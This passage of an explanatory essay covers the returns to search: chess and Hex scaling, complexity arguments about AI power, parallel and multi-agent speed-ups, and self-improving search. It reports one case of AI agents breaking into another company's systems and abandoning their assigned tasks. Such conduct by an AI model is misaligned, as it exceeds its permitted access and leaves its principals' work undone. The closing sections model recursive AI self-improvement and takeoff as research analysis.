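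Branch and bound applies the same idea to problems without an opponent. The travelling-salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through *n* cities. Suppose the best complete tour so far is 1,400 km long, and a partial tour already covers 1,000 km. If a quick calculation shows that finishing the partial tour will take at least 500 km more, no tour that begins this way can be the shortest, so the program discards them all. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound from their theorem because it uses the costs of partial solutions.

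Gwern Branwen notes in his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* that researchers have solved travelling-salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. The number of possible tours through that many cities has more than 386,000 digits.

Local search doesn't guarantee finding the best answer. It starts from any complete tour and keeps making small changes that shorten it, such as reversing a stretch of the route. There are only about *n*²/2 possible reversals, so each step takes little computation, but the search can get stuck at a tour that no small change improves, even when a shorter tour exists.

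For many purposes, a tour close to the shortest is good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Researchers can prove such a figure without knowing the shortest tour by calculating a length that no tour can be shorter than.

The number of candidates in a space is a poor guide to how hard it is to search. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a logical formula, and there are 2ⁿ assignments. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen reports turning a planning task into a formula with 19.89 million variables and solving it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The solver never had to undo a choice. Rintanen calls this an extreme case, and the formula's structure made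 it easy. The search for a 128-bit encryption key can also be written as a formula, with a tiny fraction of the variables, but no known solver can crack a good cipher this way.

### How playing strength grows with search

Chess programmers have measured the returns to search for more than forty years. In 1982, Ken Thompson matched his program Belle, then the world computer champion, against copies of itself that looked one ply further ahead, a ply being a single move by one player. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected the results of this and later experiments:

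| Program and year | Advantage of the stronger side | Average gain in Elo | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | One extra ply, depths 3 to 8 | 246 | 20 |
| Belle, 1983 | One extra ply, depths 4 to 9 | 217 | 20 |
| TechMate, 1988 | Twice the time | 156 | 32 or more |
| Hitech, 1990 | One extra ply, depths 4 to 9 | 195 | 16 |
| Zugzwang, 1994 | Twice the speed | 109 | 50 |
| The Turk, 1997 | One extra ply, depths 3 to 9 | about 200 | 80 |

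The chess computer Belle's strength rose almost in a straight line with search depth, although most people had expected the gain from each extra ply to shrink. A constant gain per ply still means the rating grows only as the logarithm of the search effort. If each ply takes six times as much search as the last, 200 Elo per ply comes to nearly 80 per doubling of search effort.

Heinz showed that the matches were too short to settle whether returns diminish. By his formula, a score of 75 per cent over 20 games is compatible with any advantage from about 40 to 480 Elo. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

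Heinz then ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. As depth increased, the side searching one ply deeper won less often and drew more often, while its loss rate stayed steady. The results showed diminishing returns to depth with 95 per cent confidence. Haworth's later recalculation suggests the evidence was stronger than Heinz had reported.

Newer engines show the same pattern, although most of the tests come from hobbyists. In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller matched Komodo 9.3 against itself with doubled thinking time, playing 3,000 games at each setting, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The forum thread *Doubling of time control* lists the gains, starting with 144 Elo for the first doubling and 133 for the second. In the same thread, Kai Laskos estimated that at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800, every game would be a draw and doubling would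 gain nothing. He later withdrew some of his more general claims.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, halving Stockfish's thinking time lowered its rating by only 14 Elo, compared with a usual estimate of 70. The match had 100 games, too few to tell 14 Elo from zero, but other tests cited there also show that halving the time has a smaller effect when engines have plenty of it and a larger one when they have very little.

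Part of this flattening comes from how chess is scored. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, two nearly perfect players will almost always draw, and their ratings will converge even if one searches far more. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, guesses that doubling would be worth more under rules without draws. Such rules would separate the effect of scoring from the effect of search.

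Hex comes close to that test. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides, and draws are impossible. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. It used AlphaZero, which learns entirely by playing against itself and uses a tree search to improve its moves. The program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

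Networks trained with very little compute played no better than chance. Beyond a threshold, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, until it reached perfect play and stopped rising. Before that point, the gains did not shrink as much as they did in Heinz's results.

Jones compares this with a simple game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two-thirds of the time, which is a 120 Elo advantage. This is true for any distribution without ties, because only the order of the numbers matters. Elo can therefore rise steadily with each doubling of draws while the best draw hardly improves.

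Jones describes the chance of winning at Hex with twice the compute as roughly the same two-thirds, but 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute is about 150 per doubling, which gives a 70 per cent chance of winning. The strength underlying the rating therefore grew as compute to the power 1.25, which is slightly superlinear, while Elo itself grew logarithmically.

The experiment also shows how much structure the networks found. Going from an 8×8 to a 9×9 board adds 17 cells. Each cell can be empty, black or white, so the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, but the compute needed for perfect play rose only sevenfold. A sevenfold increase for each step in board size is still exponential growth. If the trend continued, a 19×19 board would need 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, times as much compute as a 9×9 one.

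Those figures are for training compute. When Jones gave a trained network more search during play, its rating followed an S-shaped curve, with little gain at either end. Each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search during play, until the search was down to a single position. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to the earlier points on one of these curves and accurately predicted the later ones.

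*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* found that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago also rose with the logarithm of training compute, at similar rates. This regularity lets a developer predict the compute needed for a given rating, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out. But these are small board games with perfect rules and a clear winner, and the slope for one game is not an estimate of the slope for AI design.

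### Does computational hardness keep AI weak?

Some sceptics argue that hard problems will keep AI from becoming much more powerful than people. The technology writer Ramez Naam points to computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power as in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still difficult because the computation required rises steeply with their size. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs.

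*Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the missing steps of the argument:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are computationally hard, like the travelling-salesman problem.
2. An agent can solve hard tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
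6. So even if an AI becomes the best agent, its consequences will be small.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all of them together do too.

The conclusion would be that intelligent machines change little. Gwern accepts that the argument is valid but rejects premises 1 to 5 as false or questionable and also disputes premise 7.

The reply to premise 1 is that proofs of hardness usually concern methods that are exact, work on every instance and stay fast in the worst case. An agent often doesn't need all three. It can use randomness, accept a nearly optimal answer, or specialise in the instances that occur. It can also change the problem, as warehouse operators do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always determine their position. The travelling-salesman and satisfiability results count against premise 2 for the same reason. Chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of success,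 are also computationally hard in their general form, yet programs surpassed people at both.

Gwern objects to premise 3 because complexity theory ignores constant factors. Better code and specialised hardware can make a program thousands of times faster, and a powerful agent can also acquire more computers. Two agents facing the same mathematical limits can therefore differ greatly in what they achieve.

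This reply is weaker than it looks. If the computation needed for a task of size *n* grows as 2ⁿ, a thousandfold speed-up raises the largest size an agent can handle from 100 to only 110. If it grows as *n*², the same speed-up raises that size from 100 to more than 3,000. Premise 3 therefore still holds for tasks that are exponential and that an agent has to solve exactly. Extra speed alone won't let an agent escape it, but a better method can, as when alpha-beta search doubled the depth that chess programs could reach.

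On premise 4, Gwern argues that small advantages can bring large rewards. A racehorse can win by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste can beat rivals whose profit margins are only a few per cent. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cat brains, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans transformed the planet. The comparison is loose, because humans also have language and culture.

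Small advantages can also accumulate, which is the objection to premise 5. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the engine Komodo reached 3358 in 2016, so Komodo's expected score against him in a single game is 94 per cent. If each game were an independent win or loss with those odds, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time.

Premise 7 leaves out the fact that software can be copied. A program only as capable as a person could still transform society if millions of copies ran at once.

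Knocking out one premise leaves the conclusion unsupported, but it doesn't prove that AI will be powerful. The replies to premises 4, 5 and 7 also concern an AI's influence on the world. A narrow lead can win a market without making the leader any better at designing its successor. For self-improvement, premises 1 to 3 matter most. (Naam's claim that each AI would design a less intelligent successor is about compounding, not about hardness as such.)

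Computational hardness limits what any system can do. Unless someone finds an unexpected method, no AI will guess a well-chosen encryption key or find the provably best design in a large space without exploitable structure. But a self-improving system only needs a design better than its current one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly argues that robots in conflict with humans would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours.

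Complexity theory offers little guidance on how much a better heuristic helps, so that has to be measured. In the test *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a version of Stockfish that used a neural network to judge positions matched the older version while searching one-sixteenth as many positions. The network was therefore worth four doublings of search, or about 100 Elo at 64 million positions a move, which means each doubling added only about 25 Elo in that range. The older version is about twice as fast, so with equal thinking time the gain was 50 to 60 Elo.

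A better heuristic may also change how quickly the returns to search diminish. Guid and Bratko had three chess programs analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games to increasing depths. How the returns diminished depended on the quality of the program's evaluation function. A curve measured with today's heuristic may therefore not hold for the next one.

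## Does searching in parallel change the returns?

Adding processors makes a search faster but doesn't make each evaluation more useful. In a very large finite space, *k* processors test at most *k* times as many candidates as one processor in the same time. The best result is the same as if one processor had tested all those candidates. Searching in parallel doesn't reduce the total work and often increases it.

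Some researchers have reported speed-ups greater than *k*. Apart from hardware effects, these disappear in a comparison with the best sequential search.

### Why the speed-up can't exceed *k*

Suppose ten processors finish a search in one hour. A single processor can imitate them by carrying out the first step of each in turn, then the second step of each, and so on. It finishes in at most ten hours, plus some time for switching. The best sequential method therefore needs at most ten hours, and the ten processors are at most ten times as fast. If *T*₁ is the time of the best sequential method and *T*ₖ the time of *k* processors,

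*T*₁ ≤ *k* × *T*ₖ, so *T*₁/*T*ₖ ≤ *k*

Faber, Lubeck and White published this argument in 1986. By the same argument, a parallel search can't need fewer total operations than the best sequential search, because a single processor could run the same operations one after another.

The argument assumes that the single processor can store everything the ten are working on and reach it equally quickly. This isn't always true of real machines. Ten computers have ten times as much fast memory as one, so a table of earlier results that would overflow one computer's fast memory may fit in theirs. The speed-up can then exceed tenfold, with the excess coming from the added memory.

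Many searches fall well short of *k* because some steps have to happen one after another. Suppose one round of a search takes 100 minutes on one processor, 95 for testing candidates and 5 for choosing the winner and preparing the next round. If 100 processors share the testing, the round takes 5.95 minutes, a speed-up of only 16.8. Even with unlimited processors the round takes 5 minutes, so the speed-up never passes 20. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share *s* of the work can't be divided,

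speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

### Dividing up a finite space

Blind search is the easiest kind to divide among processors. If there is one target among *N* candidates, one processor needs about *N*/2 tests on average. If *k* processors each search a separate part of the space, the average time falls to about *N*/(2*k*) tests. This speed-up is linear, but the total work is still about *N*/2 tests.

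For machines that each test a million candidates a second, the average times are:

| Machines | 10¹² candidates | 2¹⁰⁰ candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 days | 20 quadrillion years |
| 1,000 | 8 minutes | 20 trillion years |
| 1 billion | half a millisecond | 20 million years |

A thousand machines cut the smaller search from a week to about ten minutes, but a billion machines make no practical difference to the larger one. If each candidate is a combination of on/off switch settings, doubling the number of machines lets the search cover only one more switch in the same time, and a billion times as many machines add about 30.

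These times assume that no two machines test the same candidate. If the machines draw candidates at random, they sometimes repeat each other's tests. After *N* draws, the chance that a particular candidate is still untested is (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 37 per cent, so the draws have covered only about 63 per cent of the space. Covering 99 per cent takes 4.6*N* draws.

Finding the target by random draws takes *N* tests on average, twice as many as a coordinated search. The speed-up is still linear, because *k* machines drawing at random are *k* times as fast as one. If each machine remembers its own tests but not the others', the average time is *N*/(*k* + 1), which is still nearly twice that of the coordinated search when *k* is large.

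Machines that draw candidates uniformly at random from a very large space hardly ever repeat a test. In a trillion draws from 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the chance of even one repeat is about 1 in 2.5 million. Duplication is more likely to come from how candidates are generated. Ten copies of a language model that all tend to propose the same few designs will test those designs repeatedly, however large the space is. Growth models use a duplication parameter to represent such losses among researchers.

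### What more machines do for quality

A thousand machines working for an hour make as many independent draws as one machine working for a thousand hours. The best draw doesn't depend on when or where the draws were made, so the curves for repeated draws apply unchanged to parallel search.

If each machine makes one draw and quality is normally distributed, going from a million machines to a billion raises the expected best draw only from about 4.9 to 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected best rises from 14.4 to 21.3. For a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with exponent 2, it becomes about 32 times as large, still far less than the thousandfold increase in machines. Whenever the mean is finite, the expected best is a concave function of the number of draws, so the gain cannot be superlinear.

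Searching in parallel also doesn't change the limit set by an imperfect verifier. In the earlier example, where the limit was 69 per cent, adding machines only gets the search to that limit sooner.

### Where superlinear speed-ups come from

Suppose a program searches a tree of possibilities whose left and right halves each contain a million positions, and it always finishes the left half before starting on the right. If the only solution is the 1,000th position in the right half, the program finds it after 1,001,000 steps. With two processors, one for each half, the search takes 1,000 steps, which is 1,001 times faster.

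The single processor was slow because of the order in which it searched. If it had alternated between the two halves, it would have found the solution after 2,000 steps, and the speed-up from the second processor would have been 2. On another problem, where the solution is the 1,000th position in the left half, the original program also needs only 1,000 steps, so the second processor gives no speed-up.

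In 1984, Lai and Sahni showed that adding processors to a parallel branch and bound search can speed it up by a larger factor than the increase in processors. It can also slow the search down, because the processors explore parts of the tree that a sequential search would have ruled out. Rao and Kumar later analysed simple backtracking, which explores a branch until it fails and then returns to the last choice. They found that the average speed-up is linear when solutions are spread evenly over the tree and superlinear when they are not. The simulation argument still holds, because their baseline is a single processor that searches the parts of the tree one after another.

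Random choices within a program can have the same effect. Suppose each run of a solver has a 10 per cent chance of finishing in 1 minute and otherwise takes 1,000 minutes. One processor needs 900 minutes on average. With 50 processors running independently, at least one is almost certain to get a short run, and the average falls to 6.1 minutes. The speed-up is 146, nearly three times the number of processors.

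But a single processor could stop every run after 1 minute and start again with new random choices, and it would then need only 10 minutes on average. If the 50 processors also restart every minute, they need 1.005 minutes on average, so the speed-up is just under 10. They also do five times as much total work as the single processor, since most of the 50 runs in that first minute are unnecessary.

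Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the distribution of run times is known, the best strategy for one processor is to restart after a fixed, well-chosen time. For unknown distributions, they gave a universal schedule, with runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, whose expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Gomes and colleagues showed in 2000 that long runs are a problem in practice, because the run times of backtracking solvers often had heavy tails. Random restarts removed these tails.

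### Predicting the speed-up from run times

The speed-up from independent runs depends on the distribution of run times on one processor. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out this relation for programs whose answers are always correct but whose run times are random. Each of *k* processors runs the same program with different random choices, and all of them stop when the first one finishes. If *F*(*t*) is the chance that one run finishes by time *t*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs does is

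1 − (1 − *F*(*t*))^*k*

The speed-up is the average time of one run divided by the average time of the fastest of *k*.

If run times are exponentially distributed, a run that has already lasted an hour is no closer to finishing than a new one, and *k* independent runs in parallel give a speed-up of exactly *k*. Run times for random draws from a very large space follow this distribution almost exactly.

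Most programs also need some minimum time to set up or to work towards an answer, however lucky their choices are. If the minimum is *x*₀ and the rest of the run time is exponential with mean *m*,

speed-up = (*x*₀ + *m*)/(*x*₀ + *m*/*k*)

The speed-up from independent parallel runs is at most the average run time divided by the shortest possible run time. In an example that Truchet and colleagues plot, a run takes at least 100 steps, plus 1,000 more on average. Ten processors give a speed-up of 5.5 and a hundred give 10, but no number of processors can reach 11.

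In the opposite case, a program becomes less likely to finish in the next minute the longer it has been running. Then *k* independent runs in parallel give a speed-up of at least *k* over a single uninterrupted run. A single processor also gains from restarting such a program, so the apparent superlinearity is a sign that the sequential program needs restarts.

Truchet and colleagues tested their predictions on three standard puzzles, using a program that starts from a random arrangement and repairs it step by step. The predicted speed-ups closely matched the measured ones on up to 100 processor cores and were off by about 20 per cent on up to 256. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach to local search for the satisfiability problem.

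### Quantum computers gain less from parallelism

Dividing a search among *k* quantum computers makes it only √*k* times as fast. Each computer searches *N*/*k* of the *N* candidates, which takes Grover's algorithm on the order of √(*N*/*k*) rounds. *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 2008) proves that no other way of using the machines is faster, even if they share entangled states.

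This is because, while the chance of success is small, each extra round of an uninterrupted quantum search adds more to that chance than the round before. Running *t* rounds on each of *k* machines finds the target with a probability of about 4*kt*²/*N*, so doubling the number of machines doubles the chance, while doubling the rounds quadruples it.

In the earlier example, one quantum computer searches 2¹⁰⁰ candidates in about two weeks. A million such computers would finish in about 20 minutes, which is only a thousand times as fast, so they would do a thousand times as much work in total. *Generalized Quantum Search with Parallelism* points out that splitting the search still has a practical advantage, because each machine has to keep its fragile quantum state intact for less time.

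More recently, researchers have looked for better ways to divide the task. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) shows that the straightforward way of running searches for only part of the target's address in parallel is no faster than established methods.

### Agents that build on each other's results

The processors discussed so far share almost nothing except a signal that one of them has finished. AI agents can also share good candidates when they find them, so that the others can start from there.

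The recentring search described earlier, in which each draw is centred on the best candidate so far, shows how valuable this can be. The table compares ways of making 100 draws:

| Arrangement | Rounds | Best result, in standard deviations above the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, one draw each | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 agents that don't share results | 10 | about 7 |
| 10 agents that share the best result after every round | 10 | 15 |
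| 1 agent | 100 | 40 |

Sharing results more than doubles what ten agents achieve. But the single agent gets furthest with the same total work, because each of its draws can build on all the earlier ones. When ten agents draw at once, none can use the others' results until the next round.

If time is limited instead of work, more agents help. Over 100 rounds, one agent reaches 40, ten agents that share their finds reach 154, and a thousand reach 324. A thousand agents progress about eight times as fast as one. Heavier tails would make the extra agents more valuable, but this example is already optimistic because it assumes that every find improves the generator by its full amount and that sharing has no overhead.

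In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) examines how many extra operations it takes to share information. In his simplest example, two components each hold one bit and have to report whether the bits differ. A single process that holds both bits needs 5 operations. Two components with fixed roles, one sending its bit and the other reporting the answer, need 13. Without roles, both send and both report, which takes 18. Choosing roles takes three extra operations once and then saves five on every later task. Components that can't communicate can't solve the task, since neither knows the other's bit.

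A group can therefore do things its members can't do separately, yet need more total work than one system with the same resources. The work of organising a group can also grow faster than the group. Sunehag considers *n* workers and *n* roles, where each role suits exactly one worker, who can be found only by trial and error. In the worst case this takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 trials, which is 45 for ten workers and nearly 500,000 for a thousand. These examples consider only the work of coordination, and they don't estimate how much of it real AI agents need. Many teams of AI agents can avoid the matching problem because their members are identical copies, any of which can fill any role.

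Sharing can also draw agents away from their work. Sunehag describes the reports on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents used shared files as message boards, and some abandoned their assigned tasks to join projects they read about there.

### Experiments that vary the number of agents

Some experiments with teams of language-model agents give every team the same computing budget, which tests whether dividing the work hurts performance. Others test something different by letting the budget grow with the team.

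*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on the same total budget, in 260 configurations covering six benchmarks and models from three companies. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse, because splitting the budget left each agent with too little to reason through the whole sequence.

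Extra agents also tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked their results. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model from these patterns. It explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing.

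How much adding agents helps also depends on how different they are. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) varied team size from 2 to 16 agents while keeping the total number of model calls fixed. Adding identical agents gave diminishing returns, and mixed teams consistently did better than larger teams of identical agents.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. Its formula distinguishes teams in which this number keeps growing with team size from those in which it hits a ceiling. Correlated errors can create such a ceiling. By a standard result in statistics, if the errors of any two agents have correlation *ρ*, the average of *k* agents' estimates is only as accurate as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation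 of 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 9.2, and no team is equivalent to more than 10.

Even when the budget grows with the team, performance can peak and then fall. *OSC* (2025) tests a method for helping agents track what their teammates know. The win rate rose from 72.3 per cent with two agents to 81.4 per cent with six, then fell to 77.5 per cent with ten. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared groups of 10 and 20 agents on tasks that required them to help each other. Doubling the group generally raised the total output of competent models, but efficiency per agent fell for every model. It fell from 44.6 to 18.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 95.1 to 30.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

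Adding agents also gives each agent more text to read, which could lower performance by itself. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the team from one to eight agents and includes a control that pads the inputs to a constant length with neutral filler.

None of these results is a parallel speed-up, which requires comparing the time that different teams take to reach the same score. The closest evidence is an estimate by Toby Ord, which Sunehag reports, from curves that OpenAI published for teams on a benchmark called SEC-Bench Pro. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about twice as many again. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If all agents write at the same speed, this implies:

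| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | about 2 | about ½ | about 2 |
| 16 | about 4 | about ¼ | about 4 |

With *k* agents, the speed-up is roughly the square root of *k*, as it is for quantum computers, though for a different reason. Three points read from one benchmark's curves are too few to establish a law, but they suggest that the speed-up for current agents is well below *k*.

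The comparison may change on longer tasks. A model's context window holds a limited amount of text, about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model has to compress its earlier reasoning when the window fills up. Ord guesses that a single agent's returns would drop somewhat at that point, which could make teams more competitive. But agents in a team can't read all of each other's reasoning either, so they also rely on compressed summaries. He thinks there may be a real effect but finds it hard to identify precisely.

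### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI has used a far larger team of agents than any of these experiments. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time. This settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

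The agents took about 88 hours, sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems in the project would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

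Searching in parallel probably saved a great deal of time. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would take 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. But nobody knows how many tokens a single agent would have needed. It might have avoided much duplicated work, or it might never have found the proof.

The agents also built on earlier results. Nearly 100 agents had first spent about 50 hours answering a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged different groups to try different approaches, combined the most useful ideas from each and shared them with the groups. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

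OpenAI's account doesn't compare groups that had this guidance with groups that didn't, so it can't show how much the sharing contributed. It also doesn't show how returns scale with the number of agents, because the Euler and Navier–Stokes teams, which differed in size, worked on different problems, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the project. To measure the returns to more agents, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same problem several times with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and compare the hours and tokens each team needed.

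## What happens when a search also improves the searcher?

Extra processors test more candidates in the same time, but they don't change the search method. A searcher can also use some of its effort to improve that method. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much searching remains.

### When a better method repays its cost

Suppose a search has *R* evaluations left. Finding a better method would take as much work as *M* evaluations and would make each remaining evaluation *s* times cheaper. The total then changes from *R* to *M* + *R*/*s*, so the investment pays if

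*R*(1 − 1/*s*) > *M*

If a search has a million evaluations left, doubling its speed saves 500,000, so looking for a faster method is worthwhile if it takes fewer evaluations than that. With 1,000 left, the limit is 500. If the attempt has only a one in ten chance of success, the limits fall to 50,000 and 50.

Each further doubling saves half as much as the one before, because less work is left to save. Suppose the price also rises tenfold each time:

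| Doubling | Price | Work left before it | Saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 499,000 |
| 2nd | 10,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 240,000 |
| 3rd | 100,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 |
| 4th | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 62,500 | −937,500 |

The searcher should stop after three doublings. Its method is then eight times as fast, but the whole job still takes 236,000 units of work, about a quarter of the original amount, because the improvements themselves took 111,000. A fourth doubling would reduce the total work only if the job had started with more than 16 million evaluations.

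In this example, a faster method speeds up the main search but not the search for better methods. If it sped up both, the effort needed to find each of the four doublings would be 1,000, 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000. The fourth doubling would still take more effort than it saves, because each doubling is ten times harder to find than the last, while the speed only doubles.

The feedback matters more when difficulty rises slowly. If each doubling were only twice as hard to find as the last, five doublings would be worth finding without feedback, and the job would take about 62,000 units. With feedback, every doubling would take 1,000 units to find, so nine would be worth finding and the job would take about 11,000 units.

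Improvements can also take work to maintain. Sunehag considers a component that takes *C* units of work to build and *κ* units per task to maintain, and saves *Δ* units per task. It yields a net saving after *H* tasks if *H*(*Δ* − *κ*) > *C*. If the component instead saves one unit only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has saved ten units after a thousand tasks, and any constant amount of maintenance per task eventually adds up to more work than the component saves.

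### A search with a perfect map

In Wang's model, a program hands over the search whenever it proposes one with a better score. The score of a program is the average number of proposals it takes to reach the target from there, counting all the switches on the way. In the example with four programs, program 1 is the target:

| Program | What it proposes | Average proposals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (the target) | 0 |
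| 2 | Program 1 (75%) or program 3 (25%) | 1.33 |
| 3 | Each of the four programs (25%) | 2.67 |
| 4 | Program 2 (58%) or itself (42%) | 3.06 |

Program 4 never proposes the target, but it often proposes program 2, which is good at finding it. Program 4 therefore reaches the target faster than uniform random sampling, which takes 4 draws on average.

Wang then simulated much larger sets, from 2 programs up to 2²⁰, or about a million. The search started from a program that proposed all the others with equal probability. Every other program proposed only 10 to 100 randomly chosen programs, with random weights. The average number of proposals needed to reach the target rose by about the same amount each time the set doubled, so it grew with the logarithm of the number of programs, *N*. In a blind search, the number of proposals needed grows in proportion to *N* itself. All 100 runs on one set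 of 2²⁰ programs reached the target.

The logarithm comes from how the programs are connected. Each program proposes about 55 others on average, so about 55 programs can propose the target directly. About 3,000 can propose one of those 55, and about 166,000 are three steps from the target. In a set of a million, almost every program can reach the target within four steps, and a much larger set needs only a few more. The score shows which proposals lead closer to the target.

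These scores are difficult to compute. Wang's procedure begins at the target and works outwards, always adding the program with the fewest expected steps to the target, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes on a road map. This requires knowing in advance what the target is and what every program proposes. Scoring *N* programs takes time proportional to *N* log *N* plus the total number of possible proposals, which is why the procedure took longer than trying every program once.

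Wang calls the design of a practical score an open problem. He suggests giving each program a design task and scoring the result. He also notes that nobody had studied how the process behaves when the score is biased or noisy.

In the small example, a single scoring error that ranks program 4 above program 2 makes a third of the searches that start at program 3 fail. Each of these searches is equally likely to switch first to program 1, 2 or 4. If it switches to program 4, it stays there, because program 4 proposes only itself and program 2, which now scores lower. If program 3 had never switched, it would have found the target every time, after 4 proposals on average.

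### A landscape that decides the outcome

The blogger niplav (2020), in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, simulated an AI that searches for better versions of itself on a grid. Each point on the grid stands for an algorithm, and its height measures how good the algorithm is. The AI's intelligence is the height of its current point multiplied by the hardware it owns. In every round it does three things:

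1. It buys hardware, which raises its intelligence by 0.1 per cent.
2. It climbs to the best neighbouring point, if that is higher.
3. It tests every point in a box around itself and moves to the highest one.

A more intelligent AI searches a larger box. The number of points in the box grows with the square of the AI's intelligence, so an AI that becomes ten times as intelligent can test a hundred times as many candidates per round. niplav calls the exact relation more or less arbitrary.

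niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids, the largest with about 43 million points. In nine of the runs, the AI's intelligence jumped suddenly at least once after the first round. One of these jumps made it about 16 times as intelligent. All five runs without such a jump took place on the five smallest grids, which had fewer than 300,000 points each. The box may simply have covered most of these small grids almost at once. On one of them, the height of the AI's position went from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in the first four rounds. It then stayed at 246, and only the purchased hardware still added anything.

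The jumps depend on the shape of the landscape. niplav generated the heights with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing mountain ranges in computer graphics. Neighbouring points have similar heights, and high peaks can lie beyond the edge of a small box. The AI jumps when the box grows just large enough to include one. niplav objects that real algorithms probably differ far more in quality, since most are useless and a few are excellent. In a later discussion, niplav no longer endorsed the model much and called its values "way too normally distributed".

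A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI of intelligence *i* tests *i*² points with independent heights, drawn from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. An AI of intelligence 100 then tests 10,000 points per round:

| Pareto exponent | Average height of the best point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | The AI rarely finds anything better than itself |
| 2 | 177 | It grows by about the same factor every round |
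| 1.5 | about 1,240 | The growth factor itself rises every round |

With the same search rule, the AI stalls under one of the three distributions, grows exponentially under another and grows faster than exponentially under the third. A normal distribution has a thinner tail than any of these, so the AI would stall under it too. Since nobody knows the distribution for real learning algorithms, the model can't predict whether an AI would take off.

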